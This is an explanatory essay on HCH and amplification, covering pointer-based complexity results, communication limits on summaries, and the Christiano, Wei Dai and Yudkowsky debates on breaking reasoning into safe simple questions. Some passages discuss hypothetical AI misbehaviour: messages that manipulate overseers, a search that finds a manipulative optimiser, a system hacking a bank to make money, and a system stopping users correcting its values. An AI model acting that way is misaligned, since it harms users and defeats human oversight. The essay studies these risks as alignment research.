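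A budget of a billion operations is more than enough for this, but with a budget of one million the result depends on how the copies divide it. If every copy splits his budget evenly between the two halves, each branch runs out while it still has a handful of numbers to search, so no copy opens any number. If each copy instead gives everything he can spare to the first half, and then whatever is returned to the second, the tree gets through about a fifth of the list and can report the largest number found so far.

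How the list is stored also matters. Ought describes a book stored as a chain, in which each message contains a few sentences and a pointer to the rest. Following a million numbers stored this way from one end to the other would take a million steps, whereas many copies can work on the halved list at once.

Pointers also make it easier to reuse work. Every copy who receives a list question sees the same text before opening anything and makes the same decision, to open the pointer. Ought notes that the system can store such a decision once and apply it whatever the pointer refers to. In this example, one stored decision covers nearly two million nodes.

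### What each kind of pointer makes possible

The maths depends on whether pointers can lead only to the original input or also to messages that the nodes write themselves.

| What messages may contain | Window needed for an input of length n | What the tree can solve |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text only | Room for the whole input | Anything a computer can solve in 2^O(s) steps, for a window of s bits |
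| Read-only addresses into the input | O(log n) bits | Exactly P |
| Pointers to newly written messages | Room for a few labels and the messages they lead to | Every decidable problem |

A problem is decidable if some program always halts with the right answer, however long it takes. Computer scientists call this class R.

**Read-only addresses.** An address needs about log n bits, so a window of O(log n) bits can hold a fixed number of addresses and some notes of similar length.

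Such a tree can solve only problems in P. Suppose the window is c × log₂ n bits for some fixed c. Fewer than 2 × n^c different texts are short enough to fit in it, so there are at most that many different questions. The input is the same for every node and never changes, so each question has one answer. One computer can therefore fill in a table of answers, as it can for weak HCH under the same assumptions. Here the number of rows, the number of passes and the length of each visit are all polynomial in n, so filling in the table takes polynomial time.

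The tree can also solve every problem in P. A machine for such a problem runs for at most n^k steps on an input of length n, for some fixed k, so the step number and offset in Hubinger's questions need only about k × log₂ n bits each. Nodes asked about step 0 look up the relevant character of the input instead of holding the whole input.

The same result has long been known for machines with a stack, a memory that shows only its top entry. Aubert, Bagnol and Seiller (2015), in *Memoization for Unary Logic Programming*, go over the proof that machines with a finite set of states, several heads that can only read the input, and a stack solve exactly the problems in P. The position of each head acts as an address, and the entries below the top of the stack correspond to copies of Hugh waiting for replies.

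The upper limit for these machines rests on Stephen Cook's method of storing results instead of recomputing them. *Realizable Paths and the NL vs L Problem* (2010) describes this method for a related machine that also has a small work tape. A "surface configuration" records the machine's state, its work tape, the positions of its heads and the top of its stack, but not the rest of the stack. If the work tape has O(log n) bits, so does each surface configuration, so there are only polynomially many of them. The stack may grow very long without increasing that number.

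If nodes can write messages and pass on pointers to them, the tree has unlimited memory. Hubinger proves in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* that it can then solve every decidable problem. In the proof, each node carries out one step of a Turing machine. It receives the machine's state, the symbol under the head, and pointers to the tape on the left and right. Each pointer leads to a message containing the nearest square on that side and a pointer to the squares beyond it.

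The three-step machine that took 24 nodes in weak HCH now takes three:

1. One copy receives state A, a blank square and pointers to the empty tape on either side. The rule is to write X and move right, so he writes a new message for the left side, "X, followed by [1]", where [1] leads to the old left side. He opens the right-hand pointer and finds a blank, then sends on state B, the blank and the two new pointers.
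2. The next copy writes X and moves left. He adds his X to the front of the right side in the same way and opens the left-hand pointer, where he finds the first X. He sends on state A and that X.
3. The last copy sees state A and an X, and reports that the machine accepts.

Each copy opens only one new square of the tape, however long the tape becomes. Hubinger therefore no longer needs to limit the machine's memory, only to know that the machine halts, since otherwise the chain of copies would go on forever. A computation of T steps takes T nodes, whereas the tree without pointers may grow by a factor of 2.4 with every step. Ought makes the same argument for its own version of pointers, in which each person performs one step of a universal Turing machine.

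Hubinger and Ought both suggest storing the tape as a doubly linked list, in which neighbouring squares point to each other. This fits poorly with messages that can't be changed, because each message can point only to messages that existed before it. Two one-way lists are enough, one leading away from the head on each side, as in the example.

The counting argument no longer limits the tree. A window can still show only finitely many different texts, but the answer to "What is the largest number in [1]?" depends on which list [1] points to, so a table with one row for each visible text can't contain the answers. The only remaining limit is computability. If Hugh follows fixed rules, one computer could simulate the whole tree, so no tree that always finishes can solve an undecidable problem.

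Pointers make a similar difference in market making, another scheme that Hubinger studies. In market making, one model predicts what a person will conclude, and another offers arguments meant to change that prediction. According to the updated list in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, market making reaches EXP with plain text and R with pointers, as HCH does.

### Both versions of HCH can branch

A node can ask several subquestions in both weak and strong HCH, but the names have caused confusion about this. In a LessWrong discussion, one participant described weak HCH as linear recursion, in which each node asks a single subquestion, and assumed that examples with branches must be about strong HCH. Linear recursion would suit a problem like computing 5 factorial, where a node needs only the value of 4 factorial. Another participant asked how such a chain could decide whether someone should have laser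 eye surgery, and pointed out that Vaniver's example, in which Hugh sends out three lemmas separately, came from a discussion of weak HCH. The first participant then looked again at Zhu's FAQ and Christiano's original post on strong HCH, concluded that Zhu's explanation was right, and agreed that both versions branch.

In weak HCH with polynomial windows, a branching tree reaches EXP, but if each node could ask only one subquestion, the tree could solve only problems in PSPACE. The tree would then be a single chain, and one computer could work through it using room for only a few windows and a counter, because it could recover any earlier question by starting again from the top.

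With pointers to new messages, a chain of nodes that each ask at most one subquestion can solve every decidable problem, because Hubinger's proof never uses more than one subquestion per node. Branching still saves time. Finding the largest of a million numbers takes a path of 41 nodes with branching, but at least hundreds of thousands without it if each node can open only a few messages.

### What pointers cost

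Hubinger's result depends on pointers that take almost no resources to read and that nobody can tamper with. In the Turing machine example, no copy ever sees more than a square or two of the tape, so if someone replaced the messages behind a pointer, the copies would continue with the wrong tape and nobody would notice.

Reliable pointers prevent some ordinary mistakes. In Hubinger's plain-text proof for PSPACE, every node recopies the whole tape and could miscopy any square. With pointers, a copy can't damage a part of the tape he never opens, though he can still confuse the left-hand pointer with the right-hand one. Pointers also limit what a deceptive message can do. If addresses were ordinary text, a message could lead a copy to harmful text elsewhere in the system just by including its address. A copy who can follow only the pointers he receives can't open that text unless someone passes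 him a pointer to it.

Hubinger's proof requires more of the model M than of H, the person who consults it. M must answer a question about a tape of any length in a single consultation, so it has to take account of everything behind the pointers that affects the answer. The proof limits H to a small window but places no such limit on M.

Short labels also hide the length of the real addresses. An address of b bits can distinguish only 2^b messages. Suppose every message keeps its own address permanently and addresses count as part of the window. A computation that writes a new message at each of T steps then needs addresses of at least log₂ T bits, so a window of s bits would allow at most 2^O(s) steps, as in weak HCH. The extra power in theory therefore comes entirely from not counting the length of addresses. If the system reused the addresses of unreachable messages, the limit would apply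 to how much it could store at once, and the computation could run for longer.

In practice, 64-bit addresses would rarely run out. They can label about 1.8 × 10^19 messages, enough for a tree writing a billion messages every second to run for more than 580 years. Storing that many messages at a hundred bytes each would take nearly two billion one-terabyte drives.

The number of pointers a node can see at once is a more practical limit. A 64-bit address written in ordinary letters takes 14 characters, so a page of 1,000 letters can hold at most 71 addresses. Short labels take less space, but a person looking at seventy labels would still need a way to tell which were worth opening.

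### Finding the right page

A node that can reach every part of a long text may still not know where to look in it. Recursion doesn't solve this problem, as Yang and colleagues point out for needle-in-a-haystack tasks, in which the answer is hidden somewhere in a long input.

In the construction where every context carries the whole input, a million-token input would take up nearly all of each context. The step number would add little, since even a trillion-step computation needs only 13 digits. With pointers, a node wouldn't have to carry the input, but it would still need a way to decide which part to open.

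How long the search takes depends on how the material is organised. In an alphabetical list of a million names, a copy can find the one he wants by opening about twenty entries, because he can open the middle entry each time and rule out half of the remaining list. In an unsorted list, he may have to open all million entries or send other copies to do so. A novel has no alphabetical order, so the safest way to find out why a character behaved as they did is to give each page to a different copy and ask whether it helps answer the question.

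Giving each page of a 500-page text to a separate copy takes 500 copies, plus a few more to combine their replies, which is few by the standards of HCH. But each copy has to judge its page without seeing the others. If a remark on page 40 becomes important only because of something on page 300, the copy reading page 40 has no reason to report it.

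## What is lost when no single node sees the whole problem?

Someone who reads a whole novel may notice a connection between two distant pages without looking for it, whereas copies of Hugh who each read one page can't. This suggests that some tasks need one person to keep a lot of information in mind at once.

When no single node sees the whole problem, two difficulties can arise. The parts of the problem may depend on each other, so that nobody can judge one part without knowing something about the rest. Or a person may have a skill, such as translation, that they can use only when they see the whole task. Nodes can handle dependence between parts by exchanging more messages, but even with those messages, a person may still be unable to use the skill.

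### Why one short summary is not enough

Suppose the police and a team of engineers have each written a 500-page report on a bridge collapse, and Hugh wants to know whether the reports contradict each other. In general, he can't find out by having one copy summarise each report on a single page and another copy compare the summaries, however good the summaries are.

To see why, suppose there are n statements on which the reports might disagree, such as "the inspector visited in May". The police report contains some of these statements, and the engineers' report contains denials of some of them. The reports contradict each other if any statement in the police report has its denial in the engineers' report. To make the task easier, let the last copy read all of the engineers' report but only a summary of the police report.

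The police report could contain any of 2^n selections of statements. If the summary is shorter than n bits, there are fewer than 2^n possible summaries, so two different selections must produce the same summary. Some statement appears in only one of these selections. If the engineers deny only that statement, the correct answer is "contradiction" for one police report and "no contradiction" for the other. The last copy sees the same text in both cases and gives the same answer, so he is wrong in one of them.

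Computer scientists call this the disjointness problem, because it asks whether two sets have no member in common. It belongs to communication complexity, a field that Andrew Yao founded in 1979. Researchers in this field study how many bits two people, each holding part of an input, must exchange to answer a question about the whole, however long each of them thinks. Roughgarden (2015), in *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)*, gives the argument above and adds that the summary's length must grow in proportion to n even if random choices are allowed and the answer has to be right only two thirds of the time.

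If each page of the police report contains twenty statements that the engineers might deny, a summary that always works needs 10,000 bits. A page of 1,000 letters holds at most about 4,700 bits, so even a perfect code would fill more than two pages. Real reports are usually easier to summarise, because their authors agree about most things and a sensible summariser can guess what is in dispute. The proof is about the worst case, in which any statement might be the one that matters.

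How much a summary loses also depends on the question. If Hugh wanted to know only whether the two reports contain an even number of statements in total, one bit about the police report would be enough. If he wanted to know whether two files were identical, two copies of him could choose the same random set of positions in each file and compare whether the number of 1s there is odd or even. This check detects a difference half the time, so twenty checks would all miss it less than once in a million times.

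### Going back to the text

A node in HCH normally receives a question before it reads anything, so it can look for what the question requires instead of relying on a summary written in advance. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) illustrates the advantage with a repair manual that has a yes-or-no entry for each of K error codes. One agent holds the manual and another knows which code has come up. If the agent with the manual has to write first, its message needs a number of bits proportional to K. If the other agent sends the code first, the code takes about log₂ K bits and the reply takes one. With 1,024 codes, that is eleven bits in total.

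For the bridge reports, Hugh can give each copy pointers to one police page and one engineers' page. The copy opens both and decides whether they conflict. There are 250,000 such pairs. If Hugh also wants to find contradictions within each report, he needs to compare each of the 1,000 pages with every other, which makes 499,500 pairs. Combining the answers two at a time adds 19 levels to the tree, and no copy sees more than two pages.

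This is consistent with the communication bounds. As Roughgarden notes, disjointness still requires a number of bits proportional to n even when the two people can send messages back and forth for as long as they like. But the bound applies to the total text exchanged, so each message can be small. The copies who compare pages move far more than 10,000 bits between the reports, one page at a time. Although disjointness is very hard to summarise, it is very easy to divide, because one statement and its denial are enough to settle it.

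The same bounds apply to someone who reads alone and takes notes. Their notes serve as the summary when they move from the police report to the engineers' report. If the notes are too short, the reader has to reread the reports. Someone who reads both reports p times carries notes from one to the other 2p − 1 times, so the length of the notes multiplied by the number of readings has to be at least proportional to n. Halving the length of the notes roughly doubles the number of readings needed. The same trade-off applies to a language model that works through a long text by repeatedly summarising it.

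What the nodes report also matters. In another example from Chu and Shen, one agent knows which of two equally likely connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one arrived. If each is asked for the probability that the order was correct, both honestly answer 50%, whatever they have seen. Their answers together reveal nothing, although a single bit naming the connector would have settled the question. Hugh would make the same mistake if he gave each page to a different copy and asked how likely the reports were to conflict. Each copy needs to report what its page contains, because none can reach a useful verdict alone.

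Verdicts are enough when the pieces of evidence are independent once the answer is fixed. Suppose three sensors each have a 70% chance of correctly indicating whether a machine is faulty, and a fault was as likely as not to begin with. If two sensors indicate a fault and one doesn't, the odds of a fault are 7/3 × 7/3 × 3/7, or 7 to 3. Someone who knew only the three separate probabilities of a fault, and not the readings, could calculate the same odds. Chu and Shen measure the loss by comparing the best prediction from the agents' probabilities with the best prediction from all the evidence. By this measure, the loss is zero for the sensors and one bit for the connectors.

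### When a contradiction involves many pages

Comparing pages in pairs can't reveal a contradiction if no two pages conflict. Suppose the inspector arrived before the engineer according to one page, the engineer arrived before the driver according to another, and the driver arrived before the inspector according to a third. Any two of these claims can be true together, but all three can't. The 1,000 pages contain about 166 million sets of three. If it took ten pages to reveal the contradiction, there would be about 2.6 × 10^23 sets to check.

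Copies can avoid this by writing down intermediate conclusions. One copy concludes from the first two claims that the inspector arrived before the driver, and another compares that conclusion with the third claim. A circle of ten such claims takes eight intermediate conclusions, each of which fits on one line.

A contradiction can depend on every page of a report without requiring a large context window. Suppose each of the police report's 500 pages records one payment, and the engineers' report gives a different total. The sum depends on every payment, but copies can add the payments in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on, with each copy seeing only two numbers. This takes 499 additions over nine levels.

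Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, prove how much communication such tasks require when several language models each hold part of a long input. Their results depend on how the parts are connected:

| Task | Example | Communication needed | Does dividing the input save time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up one fact | Finding the entry for an error code | A fixed amount | No, but the team can handle a longer input |
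| Tracking a state | Whether a light is on after many presses of a switch | Proportional to the number of agents | Yes |
| Following k references | Finding the friend of someone's boss, where k is 2 | Proportional to k | No |

Nodes can easily divide the work of tracking a state, because a long series of changes can have a short description. Any number of presses of a switch, for example, has the same effect as either one press or none. Following references is hard to divide, because no node can look up the boss's friend until another node has identified the boss.

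Computer scientists call the problem of following a long chain of references "pointer chasing". Two people each have a table with n entries, and every entry gives a position in the other person's table. Starting from a fixed entry, they must find the position they reach after k steps. If they take turns and send one position at a time, they exchange about k × log₂ n bits. For ten steps through tables with a million entries, that is about 200 bits. But if they may send only nine messages, the total has to be at least proportional to n/k, which here is 100,000. *Pointer Chasing with Unlimited Interaction* (Fischer, Oshman and colleagues, 2025) proves that sending one position at a time is close to the best possible method even when the number of messages is unlimited.

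If the police and engineers' reports kept referring to each other in this way, a copy would need room only for the current page and the next reference. But the tree would be deeper, with roughly one level for each reference.

Some problems have no short intermediate conclusions. Suppose each page names two people who can't work the same shift, and Hugh wants to know whether everyone can fit into three shifts. A copy who has read half the pages can't safely drop any of the restrictions, because any of them might matter later. With pointers, the copies can keep the full list outside their windows and test one possible rota at a time, but for 100 people there are about 5 × 10^47 rotas. Someone with a window large enough to hold every page would spend less time looking things up, but would still have to search the same rotas or find a cleverer method.

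When someone can state what would count as a correct answer, dependence between distant parts of the problem may require many more nodes, messages or levels, but it doesn't require one node to see everything. The copies must still decide which intermediate conclusions to write down, because recording everything that follows from each pair of pages would soon produce far more conclusions than pages. An experienced investigator might sense which facts belong together, and that ability may be harder to divide among the copies than the reports are.

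### Skills that people cannot take apart

Wei Dai, who has debated HCH with Christiano at length, proposed translation as an example of an ability that people lose when they divide a task. A fluent translator can turn a French sentence into good English but often can't explain how they chose the words. Christiano accepted the point. A person who has learned from many examples may be able to use that knowledge only by translating, in which case they can't break the task down.

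He proposed to keep breaking tasks down anyway, so that each node sees only a piece of text small enough to be safe. No node would then see a whole sentence, and the translations would get worse. If the tasks were divided far enough, he wrote, the nodes might know no French and offer only advice such as "Consult an English-to-French dictionary".

This loss occurs because a small window cuts each copy off from part of their background knowledge. Wei Dai (2018), in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, compares a translator's knowledge to the connections deep inside a large neural network, which may respond usefully only to the kind of input the network was trained on. Communication bounds don't explain the loss, since the copies could send each other a whole twenty-word sentence many times over.

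The French word *avocat*, for example, can mean "lawyer" or "avocado". A copy who sees only that word can list both meanings but doesn't know which one the sentence needs. If another copy reports that the next words mean "is ripe", a third can work out that the sentence is about an avocado. This works because the copies can easily state the reason for choosing "avocado". They would find it much harder to state why one English phrase sounds slightly too formal for the speaker.

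The size of the window makes a large difference. Christiano guessed that a person who could receive only 10^8 different inputs would probably be safe from manipulation, and that one who could receive 10^30 probably wouldn't. William Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, calculated that these limits correspond to about 10 and 38 words of typical English. A window near the upper end would fit one sentence of ordinary length, so a translator might keep much of their skill with individual sentences but lose the ability to maintain a consistent tone throughout a chapter.

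Wei Dai asked Christiano to show how copies would work out the meaning of a sentence he had chosen for its subtle ambiguity. Christiano suggested trying every way of dividing it in two. One division gives "Some of the undisciplined children in his class" and "couldn't sit still for more than a few seconds at a time". For each division, copies list the plausible meanings of both halves, and other copies judge which meanings fit together. Pointers stand for the meanings, so no copy has to read everything at once.

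The sentence has twenty words, so it can be divided in 19 places, and there are about 1.8 billion ways to keep dividing it down to single words. The work is more manageable because the sentence contains only 210 different unbroken phrases and the system can share answers about them. But Christiano said the copies would have to go much deeper to find the other reading, in which undisciplined children generally couldn't sit still. They might need to search a large database for similar expressions, whereas a fluent reader may notice both readings at a glance.

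The only sure way Wei Dai knew of for the copies to match a good translation program was to carry out its calculations by hand. Hubinger's theorem implies that this would work, given enough nodes. But the copies would be what Wei Dai called "human transistors". Hugh's own knowledge of French would contribute nothing, and somebody would already need to have the program. Saunders concludes that, for a system with very small windows, people first have to work out how to reason explicitly, and the system learns from that rather than really learning to reason from people.

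Wei Dai applies the same argument to dividing up a task. A copy who splits a request has to understand what the user meant, know how to get it done and judge what the user would object to. People do this using a great deal of knowledge they can't state. Copies who see only fragments may take a request too literally without noticing that it was ambiguous. If a user asked such a system to make money, it might hack into a bank because it hadn't worked out that the user would disapprove. Christiano replied that a competent system should easily avoid this mistake. He also counted the mistake as a lack of ability, not as a deliberate attempt to hide what the system is doing or resist correction.

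### Does insight come from connections or from skill?

Mathematicians talk about seeing why a proof works, and editors sometimes sense that an argument has gone wrong before they can find the error. Perhaps both are tracking many connections, which copies of Hugh could write down. Or they may be using skills like the translator's.

Connections may be enough, because a person reading a 500-page argument sees only a page or two at a time and gets their sense of the whole from memory. If they remember claims and how those claims support each other, copies can record the same things in messages and check the argument one step at a time.

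Even recognising a picture may be possible in small steps. Saunders quotes Christiano's account of a game, inspired by the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving, in which two players try to convince a judge about what an image shows. One player might claim that it shows a cat because there are pointy ears, and support the claim about the ears by saying that two lines meet at about 60 degrees. If the players still disagree once they reach a single pixel, the judge may look at that pixel. After three rounds, Christiano believed that an honest player could win quite easily. He thought this strongly suggested that copies of a person could classify images by following the same claims in reverse, from the pixels up.

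But a player who can see the whole picture already knows that it shows a cat before looking for reasons. The game is fairly good evidence that a judge with a tiny window can check an answer, though it was played for only three informal rounds. It is weaker evidence that copies with tiny windows could find the answer, because they would have to work out which of the picture's many lines form an ear.

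A reader's memory may also contain more than claims and connections. Wei Dai points out that people learn what others value partly through changes in the brain that nobody understands well enough to copy. Someone who has spent a month reading a difficult argument may similarly have become better at spotting its weak points without being able to write down what changed, and a fresh copy who received their notes would lack that ability.

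Deciding which argument to try seems to depend more on skill than checking a finished one, which seems to be mostly a matter of following how its parts connect. Someone could test this by giving people unlimited time and access to every page and all their notes, but letting them see only a little at once. If they eventually matched people who could read freely, the small window would only have slowed them down. A failure would be harder to interpret, since they might have missed a procedure that would have worked.

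### Making up for lost skills

Copies could write down their shared understanding in a form that any of them can query. In the discussion under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Christiano describes models and facts stored as large trees of messages. An entry about a user's values might be that in situations of type [1] the user mostly cares about [2], but that this could change if someone influenced [3]. Each numbered label would lead to much more detail.

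This solution assumes that people can put the relevant knowledge into words, or that the copies can discover it. Wei Dai gave the example of implicature, which is what a speaker suggests without stating it. If Hugh had never learned this concept, none of his copies would know it either, and asking more of them wouldn't help. Mistakes would also be hard to correct. When a neural network translates a sentence badly, its training procedure can adjust all its connections automatically. In a tree, copies who can't judge the whole sentence would have to work out which of many small answers caused the problem. Christiano's plan was to add each failure to a store of past experience and trust the copies to use it in later decisions.

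A trained model could hold the skill instead. Wei Dai asked why the person at a node shouldn't train a separate model on whatever data was available and consult it. Christiano agreed that the system might end up working this way, although he thought there were more natural ways to combine the two. For translation, there are plenty of sentences with known translations to learn from, but nobody has a comparable set of correct answers for judging new philosophical arguments.

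The copies would also need a reason to trust the model. A model that reads whole sentences is exposed to the longer inputs that small windows are supposed to keep out. Christiano thought the copies would probably have to reproduce or verify most of the model's reasoning, and that any rule that worked for no visible reason would need its own safety argument.

Christiano was also willing to accept the loss. Copies who knew no French could still consult a human translator or study translated texts, and then store what they learned. Wei Dai questioned what such a system would gain over training a model directly, when the copies did little more than follow literal instructions. Christiano answered that people who see only small inputs can still express much more than a hand-written program can. He thought it more important that training could make a working but extremely slow method fast enough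 to compete with other AI systems.

Accepting the loss makes sense only if the remaining abilities are universal, so that enough copies could reach any level of reasoning with outside help. It also assumes that the copies can learn from other people safely. Wei Dai doubted this, because large pieces of text shown to an outside expert may contain the same manipulative arguments that could mislead Hugh, while an expert who sees only small pieces can't use the skill that the copies were hoping to learn.

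## Is there a small set of simple questions from which all reasoning can be built?

Christiano thinks there may be. To protect people from manipulation, he proposed replacing the person at each node with an "impoverished overseer", who can respond only to the billion most common questions. If enough of these overseers could together reach any level of reasoning, a table of their billion answers could replace them. This table would be a core for reasoning, because a computer could reason about anything by looking up simple answers in it often enough.

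Nobody has found such a set. The hardest part of Christiano's case to support is the claim that people who see only simple questions can still find good ways to break down hard ones.

### From dangerous questions to safe ones

Christiano starts with a group of people who all sincerely try to help. He assumes that some messages, which he calls attacks, would turn any of them against the task. He wants to divide the work so finely that nobody ever sees a message complex enough to be an attack. For this to work and still produce a capable system, four things have to be true:

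1. People can split every question above some low level of complexity into strictly simpler questions.
2. The questions at or below that level are too simple to be attacks.
3. A group behaves well if all its members do.
4. People who see only simple questions can still, in large enough numbers, do any kind of reasoning.

If the first three hold, a message that would corrupt one person reaches the group in harmless pieces, so the simplest attack on the group is more complex than the simplest attack on a member. Christiano hopes to repeat the process, building groups out of groups, until no feasible message is an attack.

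Christiano doesn't take the third claim for granted. Suppose one copy asks what the user wants, and another asks which behaviour is best according to that answer. Each question seems harmless, but the best way to satisfy a slightly wrong description of the user's values may be to stop the user from correcting it. He thinks people would need a better theory of this kind of failure to avoid it reliably.

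### Measuring how simple a question is

To define complexity, Christiano imagines producing questions at random. He might type random characters, or ask about something that happened to him. Half the time, he produces a random question, considers how people would answer it, and picks one of the subquestions they would ask along the way. Let µ(Q) be the probability that this process produces the question Q. Its complexity is then

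k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

With base-2 logarithms, complexity is measured in bits. A question that comes up once in 1,024 draws has a complexity of 10 bits, and one that comes up once in a billion draws has about 30. At most a billion questions can each have a probability of one in a billion or more, so someone who can answer the billion most common questions can answer every question of up to about 30 bits.

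On this measure, a question is simple if the process produces it often. A string of ten random letters is short but not simple, because there are about 141 trillion such strings and the process would hardly ever produce that particular one.

Now suppose people split every question into N subquestions. The same subquestion Q′ may arise from several different parents, Q₁, Q₂ and so on. To get Q′ by the subquestion route, the process has to choose that route (probability one half), draw one of the parents, and then pick Q′ from its N subquestions. Therefore

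µ(Q′) ≥ [µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …] / 2N.

Q′ is simpler than its parent Q if µ(Q′) is larger than µ(Q). The inequality guarantees this when Q accounts for less than 1/(2N) of the parents' combined probability, which is 1/32 when each question has N = 16 subquestions. Since 32 is 2⁵, the guarantee applies only if someone who sees just the subquestion is missing at least about 5 bits of information about where it came from.

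For a parent with a complexity of 40 bits, and assuming that all the possible parents are equally common, the guarantee works out as follows:

| Possible parents of the subquestion | Its complexity is at most |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45 bits |
| 32 | 40 bits |
| 64 | 39 bits |
| 1,024 | 35 bits |

Christiano's example of a good subquestion is "When did [a] happen?" It could come from many parent questions, such as whether [a] caused the Great Depression or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. A subquestion that repeats its parent in full and asks for the first step has only one possible parent, and the inequality allows it to be 5 bits more complex than that parent. So context that would help a copy understand their task can also stop the questions from getting simpler.

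A subquestion can be simple without meeting this condition, because the process can produce it in other ways. For example, "What is two plus two?" would be common even if only one obscure question led to it.

The required depth of the tree depends on how many bits each split removes. The 10³⁰ inputs that Christiano considered unsafe correspond to about 100 bits. Reducing that to 30 bits takes 70 levels if each split removes one bit, or 14 if each removes five.

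He wrote that there was "no way that this is the right definition" and expected that someone could do better. He thought one important ingredient would be a way of splitting questions in which any small set of subquestions could have come from a much larger set of parent questions. (Mathematicians call a network of links with this property a small-set expander.) Otherwise a few unusual questions might lead mostly to each other and never become common.

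Christiano's argument that simple questions are safe relies on testing. He estimated that a person could produce one question every 30 seconds, or about 200,000 a year, so ten people could produce two million. He guessed that people looking for attacks would find them ten to a thousand times as often as random sampling would, so a year's work by ten people would be equivalent to testing between 20 million and two billion random questions. He considered 100 million questions probably safe but didn't know how far above that number attacks would start, and the impoverished overseer has a billion questions.

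### What the impoverished overseer can't do

The fourth claim can't mean that the group keeps all its members' abilities. Christiano accepts that skills such as fluent translation would suffer, and he proves with a mathematical example that some losses are unavoidable.

Suppose a person's brain contains a random function that takes a string of 0s and 1s and returns a 0 or a 1. The only way to learn its value for a string is to read the string to the person, one digit per second, and ask. If each copy of the person works for an hour, no copy can hear more than 3,600 digits. The function's value for a string of 3,601 digits is independent of its values for shorter strings, so a team of one-hour copies can do no better than guess it, no matter how large the team is or how its members pass messages. A single person with slightly more than an hour could answer correctly.

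How much this matters depends on what the function contains. Christiano points out that if it is noise, any other noise would do as well. If it holds details of what the person values, he thinks the loss is tolerable, because the group would still know that people want to avoid disasters and stay in control, and could learn the rest later. He worries more about a function that contains knowledge of how to make accurate predictions, because a group without that knowledge might lose out to competitors who had it.

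He therefore wants a core that can keep improving. In his discussion with Wei Dai, he hoped for one that would get better at modelling a user and noticing ambiguity as more copies worked together, and said he didn't expect to find one that was already good at these things.

If people are universal at all, some core must exist, because the set of every question a person could put into words in a lifetime would be one. But that set is absurdly large, and Christiano thought that finding a small core would require a better understanding of intelligence. He thought that if amplification works well, it is about equally likely to use an explicit core that people understand or a messy one learned from people. This estimate leaves out the possibility that no small core exists, because amplification presumably wouldn't work well in that case.

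An explicit core would make the system easier to analyse and verify. Christiano suggested that looking for one might be the most useful thing the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the theory of reasoning, could do. He expected the core to automate the way people work out answers to philosophical questions, such as which theory of rational decision is correct, rather than to contain the answers.

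A table with a billion rows also needs pointers, because in weak HCH a tree limited to those billion questions could only return answers already in the table. With pointers, a few rows can support an unlimited amount of work, as in the search for the largest of a million numbers.

### Running programs is easier than finding them

If the goal were only to run any program, eight questions would be enough. A system called Rule 110 consists of a long row of cells, each containing a 0 or a 1. A cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. The new value is 0 if all three are the same, or if only the left-hand one is a 1. Otherwise it is 1. Three cells can hold only eight combinations, so there are only eight questions about what a cell's next value should be. The mathematician Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 can run any program, given the right starting row.

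Imagine a tree of people who can trace Rule 110 backwards, as Hubinger's nodes trace a Turing machine, but who answer "I don't know" to everything else. A child could learn the rule in minutes. With enough room for their questions, these people can run any program, so the tree is computationally universal. But if asked whether a bridge is safe, it will answer "I don't know", however many people it contains. Computational universality therefore doesn't imply deliberative universality. To get the tree to assess the bridge, somebody outside it would have to know how to assess bridges, write a program that did it, and translate the program into 0s and 1s.

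People with slightly more initiative could try every possible program. That works, very slowly, when they can recognise a correct answer. To prove a theorem, they could check all possible proofs in order of length, and they would eventually find one if it existed. But they would need to know how to check a proof, and many questions have no such check. For example, nobody can write down a test that separates good answers about how a society should be run from answers that merely sound good.

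A large search is also dangerous without a reliable test. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky considers a huge group of ordinary people searching for whatever they approve of most. He expects them to find something much smarter than they are that wins their approval by manipulating them. In replies included in the post, Christiano agrees that amplification would fail if the group set off a search like that, and says amplification has to improve the group's abilities in some other way.

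Yudkowsky's main challenge is how a group could understand something that none of its members understands. He imagines workers who live for one day, start out knowing arithmetic, and can learn algebra by evening. He asks how they could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that uses information about how quickly slopes change without writing out the enormous table of second derivatives. A worker might grasp a single second derivative by thinking of acceleration, but Yudkowsky chose this method because he knew of no everyday comparison that would let someone without calculus use it in a design.

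He accepts that the workers could follow the rules of a program that was itself intelligent. Each worker would then be like "an immortal dog that's been trained to operate a Turing machine". Their good intentions would not matter, because none of them would understand the whole system well enough to object to what it was doing.

He also describes a neural network that plays better Go the longer it runs, but only up to a point. Someone could train a second network to jump straight to the state the first one reaches after 100 steps and continue from there. The new network would reach the same limit sooner and then stop improving, because it learns only from the first network's outputs. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, doesn't have this problem because every game ends in a win or a loss, which corrects its evaluations.

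Christiano agreed that amplification can do no better than letting a person think indefinitely. He expected that even people with very little time would eventually reach good enough answers. He thought his disagreement with Yudkowsky was about how far people can break down intellectual work, and he wanted to settle it by finding simple tasks on which their predictions differed. The Go example proves that a reasoner can get stuck, but it doesn't establish whether people do.

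### Is there a threshold that most people have passed?

According to *Paul’s research agenda FAQ*, Christiano thinks that chimpanzees are not universal reasoners and that most humans above some level of intelligence are. Zhu supports this with a calculation about Fermat's Last Theorem. Suppose that someone with an IQ of 180, who knew only arithmetic, could prove the theorem in 2,000 years. Suppose also that a person with an IQ of 160 needs 100 years to make the progress that the first person makes in one, and that the same ratio holds between 140 and 160, and between 120 and 140. Then someone with an IQ of 120 could prove the theorem in

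2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 = 2 billion years.

Zhu argues that people have poor intuitions about what anyone could do with that much time, which seems right. The first assumption is also less strange than it sounds, because people with IQs below 180 made most of the progress in mathematics.

But the calculation assumes that every gap in ability is a matter of speed, which is what it needs to establish. If a person at any of these levels would get permanently stuck, the answer is never rather than two billion years. Three more steps of the same size would also give someone with an IQ of 60 a proof after two million billion years, and the same method could be extended down to chimpanzees, who Christiano thinks would never succeed. The pattern must break somewhere, and the calculation gives no reason to think that it breaks below 120. The calculation also concerns one person who keeps learning,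 whereas each new copy in HCH starts with the same background knowledge.

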